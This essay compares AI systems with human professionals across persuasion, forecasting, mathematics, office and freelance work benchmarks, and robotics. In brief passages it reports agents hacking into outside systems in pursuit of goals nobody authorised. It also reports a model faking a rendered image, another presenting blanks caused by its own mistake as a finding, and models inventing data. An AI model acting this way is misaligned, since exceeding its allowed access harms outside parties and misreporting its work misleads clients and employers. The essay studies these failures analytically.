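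Another objection is that many tasks give no clear feedback. If an accountant tells a client to lease an oven, nobody finds out what would have happened if the client had bought it. Developers then have to train on a substitute, such as client satisfaction, which may reward flattery. So a system's score can rise without its work improving, which the first premise doesn't account for.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, makes a version of this objection in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). The article responds to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside systems. Acemoglu suspects that the agents were pursuing measures of success that nobody could fully specify, and met them in ways nobody had authorised. He argues that intelligence in the ordinary sense is general and well adapted to its surroundings, while the AI companies may be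 building something "distorted" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, because people always choose what a system learns to aim for, and it may be extremely good at reaching a badly chosen goal. Gans has the stronger argument about a human limit, since breaking into someone else's computers takes ability, whatever the motive. But Acemoglu's worry still matters to an employer, who has little use for superhuman skill at the wrong task. As a remedy, Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains, whereas Gans thinks that this would stifle experimentation and that people can learn to manage distorted AI much as they manage one another.

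Finally, some tasks depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An accountant, for example, knows which clients exaggerate and which panic, and no training set contains this. She learned it on the job, and an AI with access to the same calls and meetings might learn it too, if clients allowed it and the system could keep learning. This looks more like an obstacle that takes time and access to remove than a permanent limit.

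### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test because Narayanan and Kapoor singled it out in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed the policy by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

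| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
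| AI held to human speed and message length | None | About 10 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The researchers also tested fundraising, with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

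The AI's advantage came from speed. It sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all groups the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from claims that were wrong.

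This counts against the view that speed rarely matters outside games. It also suggests that the advantage depends on the medium, since a reader can skim 294 words quickly, but someone at the door can't listen to a machine any faster than to a canvasser. The experiments don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a small bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests.

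When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Outside a paid study, an AI first has to get people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

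That experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show that people would have done better. A friend who kept slipping politics into conversation might have had as little effect. It does suggest that superhuman skill in a debate would help a campaign less than the laboratory results imply. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people in the real world. Tadepalli takes this as a warning that progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to vaguer ones. But the missing effect might be due more to limited reach than to limited skill. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence, which he thinks may be harder to achieve.

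### Forecasting

In forecasting, the best people to compare AI with are superforecasters, who have outstanding records in prediction tournaments. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

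Chance limits how well any forecaster can score. If an election is a 60–40 contest, a forecaster who knows this will average 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 per cent. Greater intelligence can't improve on that without new information about the voters. On other questions the information exists but takes patience to find, and an AI that can quickly read thousands of local news reports has more room to do better. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about are of each kind, so it is unclear how close superforecasters are to the limit.

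In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI models with people at forecasting. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their prediction about forecasting among those that the evidence has already falsified or soon will. The 2025 scores didn't yet support that claim, although the gap was small and closing. Those scores are now more than a year old, and AI has changed too much since then for them to show how the models of December 2026 compare.

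If AI only matched superforecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform humans at forecasting. It would still matter commercially, because there are few superforecasters and their time is limited, whereas a company could have an equally good AI forecast the outcome of every delivery, lawsuit and loan.

### Mathematics

AI has achieved dramatic results in mathematics, as we would expect in a field with almost everything that favours it. A proof is either right or wrong, and software such as Lean can check proofs written in its formal language. Mathematicians also keep posing new problems, so there is no obvious ceiling on performance.

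djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then counted how many had fallen. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The wave includes the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November while working with the company's internal Claude models.

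An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, tracked conjectures that had appeared on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within a century. At that rate, one would expect about 0.3 out of 100 problems to be resolved in six months. The two lists of problems differ, but no plausible difference would explain a nearly hundredfold gap.

Counterexamples, which a machine can hunt for by brute force, appear to be a minority of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a share of 21 per cent among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

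It is harder to say how much of the work the AI did by itself, because djbinder's wave includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps its own list of open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It withheld that credit in one case because one of the solution's authors thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. This distinction matters for jobs because a mathematician who solves a problem with AI is still doing some of the work.

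The AI also fails far more often than it succeeds. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, so 372 results is a success rate of roughly 9 per cent. By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, so the rate of complete success is about 6 per cent. Three of the proofs had to be withdrawn within days, and 14 others needed repairs. However, people had solved none of these problems, so a 6 per cent success rate is far above the human level, even though it is nowhere near the limit of what is possible.

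### One task at a time or every task at once

Even if, for each task, some AI could exceed people, it doesn't follow that a single AI could exceed them at all tasks at a price worth paying. Similarly, an athletics meeting can have a winner in every event without any athlete winning them all. People often conflate these two conclusions about AI.

The argument against a human limit strongly supports the first conclusion where results are easy to check and people are well short of perfect. Where professionals already achieve a perfect score, AI can only match them, but that is enough for full automation. For tasks with poor feedback or unrecorded knowledge, the argument only removes one reason to think AI must stop at the human level, without showing how AI could reach that level. The argument doesn't apply at all where customers are paying for a person to do the task, because AI would not be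 a person however skilled it became.

The second conclusion needs other evidence, because the argument doesn't address breadth or price. Evidence of breadth has grown. Unlike the chess and Go programs, the persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, working from written instructions. Other Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. So one family of systems can now beat experts at tasks as different as fundraising and number theory. But both tasks are done entirely in text, and neither requires running a client's affairs for a year or fixing a leaking roof.

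AI can produce new results in mathematics at low cost. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI said that finding ten advances it announced in August 2026 cost about $2,000 in total. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the October results cost $100 to $1,000 each. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the true figure is about eleven times as high, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is still low compared with the cost of the years that mathematicians had already spent on some of these problems.

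But we can't tell from a low price what the work is worth to a buyer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects that people who came to understand the ideas would find some. The accountant's advice wouldn't interest a mathematician, but clients will pay $90 an hour for it.

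## Comparing AI with people on computer work

AI has a mixed record on the ordinary tasks that make up most computer work, such as drawing up a budget, laying out a brochure or checking a contract. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41 per cent of a set of freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. In the same month, it fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks and pass marks.

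### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare AI with people fairly, researchers choose real tasks, pay professionals to do them, and give an AI the same materials. Experts then judge the results without knowing which came from the AI, and the researchers report how often the AI's work was good enough. The choices researchers make at each step can raise or lower the score. OpenAI's GDPval is a good example because Patwardhan and colleagues explain their choices in detail.

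GDPval tests AI on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on work from their own jobs. An expert would need about seven hours for a typical task. The full test has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Because each request supplies the full context, the AI's score is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary office.

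The AI's work is compared with a professional's, so the result depends partly on how good the professional is. Patwardhan and colleagues looked for people with a history of recognition, promotion and management, who are probably better than the average worker in their field. An AI that only ties with them might therefore do better work than the person an employer would otherwise hire. But each professional's product is one person's work on one occasion, and it may contain mistakes.

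Giving the AI the same materials as a person is hard, because a person also brings software, eyesight and the habit of checking a page before sending it. At first, more than half of the PDF files that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed the model to turn its files into images and check them. It inspected its work in 97 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent, and the black squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors also fell, but only from 86 to 64 per cent. With the same model and tasks, the new instructions raised GPT-5's win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred its work, by five percentage points.

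Experts from the relevant occupation then ranked the unlabelled products, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Some products still contained clues to their source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and the Grok model occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have let these clues influence their rankings.

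Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the September 2025 results. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, equal performance would score above 50 per cent. If experts called a fifth of all comparisons a tie, for example, two equally good professionals would each win 40 per cent and score 60 per cent with ties included. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so anyone comparing two scores has to check that they use the same measure.

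Experts also disagree with one another. When two compared the same products, they agreed 71 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties, and assume that every comparison has a right answer and that all graders are equally reliable, each grader must be wrong about 18 per cent of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). An AI whose work was always worse would then still win about 18 per cent of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only about 82 per cent. These errors move win rates towards 50 per cent, so the rates understate how much better or worse an AI's work is.

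Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All of the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. These models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. The 47.6 per cent is therefore best treated as a starting point that later models have probably far exceeded.

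### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that freelancers have already sold. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that 358 freelancers on the Upwork platform supplied the projects, and that the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

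In one project, a client who wanted to redesign a bathroom supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements. The freelancer had to return a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and realistic pictures of the new bathroom. Designers normally make such pictures by building a 3D model of the room and having software render it, so that the pictures match the measurements.

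GPT-5.5 returned an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it supplied was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who approved the picture would have been approving a room that didn't match the 3D model. Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, drew a more accurate plan and built a more detailed 3D model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

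The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes two other projects that Fable 5 failed, though it did better than earlier models. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but the judges found that the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. The other client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a voiceover. Fable 5's animation was smoother and matched the sound better than those of older models.

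Scores on the Remote Labor Index have nonetheless risen quickly. The November figures below are from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2, as reported by the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
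| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 40 per cent by about six points in either direction. The rise from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is about one project, which is small enough to be chance.

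It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the models themselves, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the scaffolds for the July round. Each model worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, had up to 24 hours per project, and could use a powerful graphics chip. A second AI reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center added this reviewer because models tend to rate their own work too highly.

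Employers will care about the combined result of the model and its scaffold, since they would use the best scaffold available. But the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent doesn't measure how much the models alone improved, because the older models ran in older set-ups. The November scores have the same limitation if the tools or the budget changed again.

Whether AI is worth using also depends on how much the computing costs. The July round allowed up to $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which charged more for each token. 新智元 valued the 240 projects at more than $144,000, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 every time and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, each acceptable product would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the same spending would bring the cost down to about $360.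 These are upper limits on the computing cost, because the Center set the cap so that most projects would finish below it. They exclude the cost of paying somebody to check which products are acceptable.

### Using AI to judge AI

Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an agent, an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own. The agent opened both products in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set the agent's strictness so that it passed about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3 per cent that human judges had passed.

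The researchers then gave the automated judge work by two newer models that it had never seen. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3 per cent that human judges had passed. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8 per cent and they passed 8.3 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for checking whether a new model beats an old one. But its scores, taken at face value, would suggest that both new models could already do almost a fifth of the projects.

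The Center explains that judging this work is itself difficult computer work. To discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine the shape of the room. An AI that can't use the software well enough to build the room will probably struggle to inspect it.

The new scaffold may also have contributed. An AI critic had reviewed the newer models' work, and the models had revised it. Work revised until it passes one AI's review is likely to be rated well by another AI, whether or not a client would accept it. The researchers set the judge's strictness using the older models' work, which probably hadn't gone through this process.

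GDPval's automated grader has a similar weakness. It agrees with human experts 66 per cent of the time, only five points below the rate at which experts agree with each other. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether most of the grader's mistakes favour the AI. If they do, the AI's win rate will be too high. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

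### Specialist work and a real office

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test whether AI can produce work as good as a professional's. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to test longer professional workflows. It has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including jobs in finance, law and manufacturing. More than 300 specialists helped create it.

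In the early results, the best agents of June 2026 failed about three tasks in four. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports pass rates of 24.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 22.0 per cent for Fable 5. Every leading agent the researchers tried scored zero on the hardest tasks, according to The College Fix. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports slightly higher figures, 26.2 per cent overall for GPT-5.5 and 2.6 per cent on the hardest tasks.

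Both companies have since released stronger models. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on the exam, at about 5 per cent of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

Epoch AI ran a smaller test, closer to ordinary employment, in which it tried to automate its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would receive. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

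*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The paper calls this a failure because a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. It adds that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65 per cent of the way to doing the work.

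Epoch's tasks included carrying out a small pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how many tokens each model could use, so in 22 per cent of runs the model being tested couldn't return any answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the blanks, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Astra instead treated the blanks as a key finding about what the models could do.

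This kind of mistake harms an employer more than a formatting error because it is harder to notice. Anybody can see a black square on a page, but a false finding may come with correct arithmetic and a well-written summary. To catch it, a manager would have to ask how Astra set up the experiment, and would need to know enough to run the experiment themselves.

Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model put in so much information that the graph was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. The model didn't infer from the examples how much to leave out.

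In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November. Again, none met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of those two, fell short although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

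Eleven tasks from a single research group can't represent offices in general. The conditions were also harsh in one respect, since a new employee would normally show a colleague a draft before handing in the final version. Even so, the tests included working out for oneself what the organisation would consider good, which GDPval largely leaves out.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The four tests differ in almost every choice that a researcher can make.

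| Test | Work | Conditions | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 graded tasks from 44 occupations | The request contains the full context | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 47.6% (September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A client's brief and files; in July 2026, up to 24 hours and $50 to $150 of computing | A client would accept the work as at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
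| Agents' Last Exam | More than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations | Long professional workflows | The agent passes the task | 24.0% or 26.2% (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI's workplace tests | 11 tasks in October 2026 | A new employee's context, one attempt, no help | The work meets all the requirements for an employee | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

The pass mark alone can account for a large difference between reported results. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and the AI meets each of them 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. On average it meets 90 per cent of the requirements, but it has only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of meeting all 20. A researcher who averages the requirements would report 90 per cent, while one who counts only complete successes would report about 12 per cent.

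Now suppose the AI meets each requirement 95 per cent of the time. Its average rises by only five points, but its chance of complete success triples to about 36 per cent. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the brief will miss several. But the calculation shows how the Remote Labor Index score could more than double between July and November without the models becoming twice as good at anything. The score on a test that counts only perfect work can also stay near zero for years while the work steadily improves, and then rise suddenly.

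The amount of context has a similar effect. Epoch's tasks, unlike GDPval's, required models to read through background material and work out which parts mattered, which is closer to what an employer expects. The difficulty of the medium also matters. GDPval tasks often end in a document or spreadsheet, whereas many Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D modelling, animation or sound, which require an AI to operate specialised graphical software.

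The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the professionals, and found that the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. This is surprising because researchers often summarise an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a person. That measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI.

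Some digital art and coding projects take a person hours because there is a lot to produce, and AI models can finish them in minutes. Yet in July, models couldn't reliably transcribe a piece of music or try out a game as it ran, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. The Center accepts that time horizons work well within particular fields such as coding. But across remote work as a whole, an employer can't assume that the short jobs are the ones to give to AI.

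### Training towards the test

A test is meant to represent a much larger body of work. It stops doing so if developers train their models on the test itself or on very similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT, the American university entrance exam, where the pupil's score rises by more than their knowledge.

OpenAI released the requests and reference files for the 220 GDPval tasks behind its scores. Other researchers can now check the results, but any developer can also practise on the tasks. Agents' Last Exam accepts new tasks from the public and is meant to keep growing as agents improve. New tasks make practising on the old ones less useful, but they also make scores from different months harder to compare.

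Epoch's approach has the opposite bias. Before the October test, its researchers removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, but the test scores don't reflect this. If a group keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always appear to fall short on the rest.

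The best protection against AI having practised for a known test is to try it on work that no developer could have prepared for. Mollick had a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked Fable 5.2 to turn it into a games console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. On its first attempt, the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games. One person's experiment is no substitute for a blind comparison, but such practice does not easily explain this result.

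### From a task to a job

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a selection of freelance projects, but a freelancer also has to find clients, agree a price and deal with complaints. A success rate of 41 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of remote jobs. Hinchcliffe, who expects very large job losses from AI, also warns against reading the score that way.

Nor does the success rate equal the share of time that AI saves. Imagine that the accountant gives an AI a report that would take her seven hours to write, and that she needs an hour to check what it produces. If the report is good, she has finished. If not, she writes it herself. With a success rate of *p*, she should expect to spend 1 + 7 × (1 − *p*) hours:

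- at 47.6 per cent, she spends about 4.7 hours and saves a third of her time;
- at 15.8 per cent, she spends about 6.9 hours and saves about six minutes;
- below about 14 per cent, she would do better not to use the AI at all.

Patwardhan and colleagues analysed this kind of arrangement, in which an expert tries the model and does the work personally if the result is unsatisfactory. They found that it could save time and money in the scenarios they considered. The simple version above leaves out the possibility that a failed draft may still contain something useful. It also leaves out the risk that the accountant approves a report that is wrong, since an hour's check could easily miss an error like Astra's false finding.

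The calculation also shows why AI can improve for a long time with little visible effect on a workplace. Gains below the break-even point save the accountant no time, while each percentage point above it saves her about four minutes per report. If the AI became reliable enough that she could stop checking, she would save the remaining hour as well. Hong and colleagues likewise expect employers to hand over tasks one at a time, as AI reaches the required quality on each.

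### What AI now does to a professional standard

AI is strongest on work with a clear specification and a checkable result, especially coding and data analysis. It already does many such tasks that an employer would otherwise pay a professional to do. Coding and data analysis were the leading models' best areas in Epoch's October test, and making the basic chart that Epoch now partly automates is the same kind of work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations (moving a program from one system to another) that would otherwise have been infeasible.

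AI is next most reliable at producing self-contained documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The models of 2025 were already approaching experienced professionals on GDPval, and many of their losses came from faults that better instructions or a second check could reduce. AI is less reliable at visual design, animation and 3D work. On the Remote Labor Index, which combines such freelance projects with coding and data projects, Fable 5.2's work would now be acceptable to a client on a large minority of projects, but a client can't count on it to complete a particular one.

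Operating ordinary software used to be a serious weakness for AI agents, and in July the Center for AI Safety still counted it among their worst skills, but they are improving fast. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while the company's previous model scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart describe similar progress in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where a model has to click the right things for long stretches without help. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players.

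AI does not yet reach a professional standard on open-ended work, where most of the task is deciding what to do. It can suggest promising research projects, but it struggles to design an experiment that would answer the research question or to recognise when a result came from its own mistake. In design work, it can copy the elements of a house style and still produce something a designer would not approve.

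## Comparing machines with people on physical and in-person work

An AI that matched professionals at everything on a computer still couldn't clean a hotel room or change a dressing. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. The other 63 per cent, which paid 54 per cent of wages, include at least some work that someone has to do in person.

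The two economists classified occupations using survey answers from O*NET. A single disqualifying answer was enough to rule out an occupation, so they excluded any whose workers operate vehicles or mainly walk or run, as Economics Observatory explains. They see 37 per cent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. The figure includes most teachers, which may be generous given the difficulty of teaching young children online.

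Epoch AI later counted tasks instead of jobs. It had a language model classify O*NET's task descriptions, and estimated that people could do about 34 per cent of American work tasks remotely. This is close to the earlier figure for jobs, but it includes remote tasks within jobs that can't be done remotely as a whole, such as a nurse's record-keeping.

Neither figure measures how much the economy would produce if only remote work continued. Dingel and Neiman warn in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, that jobs done at home and jobs done on site probably depend on each other. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little without builders.

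### Why physical work has been harder to automate

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. To explain this, now called Moravec's paradox, he argued that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems hard because people are not very good at it.

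The paradox still describes the AI of late 2026 quite well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Most of the models could play a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

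Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. People have written trillions of words that developers can train models on, but hardly anyone records the forces and joint angles involved in folding a towel. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google trained a robot model on 130,000 demonstrations in 2023. If each lasted half a minute, they would total about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

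Physical work also requires more reliability, because nobody can undo a broken plate or a scalded hand. A robot that puts away 40 dishes a day and handles each one correctly 95 per cent of the time will mishandle two on an average day. To have a 99 per cent chance of a day without a mishap, it could fail only about once in 4,000 dishes. A robot that improves from 95 to 99 per cent has made most of the progress a benchmark can detect, but it would still mishandle a dish every two or three days.

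Hardware is the other obstacle. An AI company can offer a new model to millions of customers on the day it is released, but somebody has to build and deliver each extra robot, and then replace its motors when they wear out.

### How robots learn

Engineers can teach a robot by demonstration. A person guides its arms through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a model until it produces similar movements from similar images. Google's 2023 model, RT-2, began as a language model that could interpret images, and after this training it could turn an instruction and a picture into a position and rotation for the gripper. Such systems, called vision-language-action models, are weak at recovering from mistakes, such as knocking over a cup, because the demonstrations seldom include those situations.

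Simulation is one way around the shortage of demonstrations. A simulated robot can practise in thousands of rooms at once without breaking anything. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, caution that simulation can't fully reproduce how objects behave in contact with each other, or the errors of real motors and cameras. A robot may therefore learn a grip that works only in the simulator.

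The newest approach uses a general-purpose model as the controller. In 2022 a language model could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but it needed other software to move the arm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can use a camera image to specify where the gripper should go next. Conventional software calculates the joint angles, the arm moves, and the model processes a new image.

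This loop is slow. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt, which lasted five seconds, to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second.

The loop also depends on giving the model the results of its last movement. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which researchers removed parts of the set-up. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier steps, Astra would pick up a block and then repeat the same failed attempt to put it down.

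### Results in simulation and on real robots

Chen and colleagues' RoboDojo benchmark has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks test whether a model can cope with unfamiliar scenes, remember what it saw, work precisely, complete long sequences of steps and follow open-ended instructions. In one, an object moves out of view on a conveyor belt and the robot has to pick out a matching one from those that follow.

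Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on the simulated tasks, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to *“话痨”Fable 5.2* from the Chinese outlet DoNews. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other testers also rank Fable 5.2 near the top. Artificial Analysis placed it second, behind the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on ten household and light industrial tasks. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 of 100 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 61. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The rooms and layouts then changed for the scored attempts.

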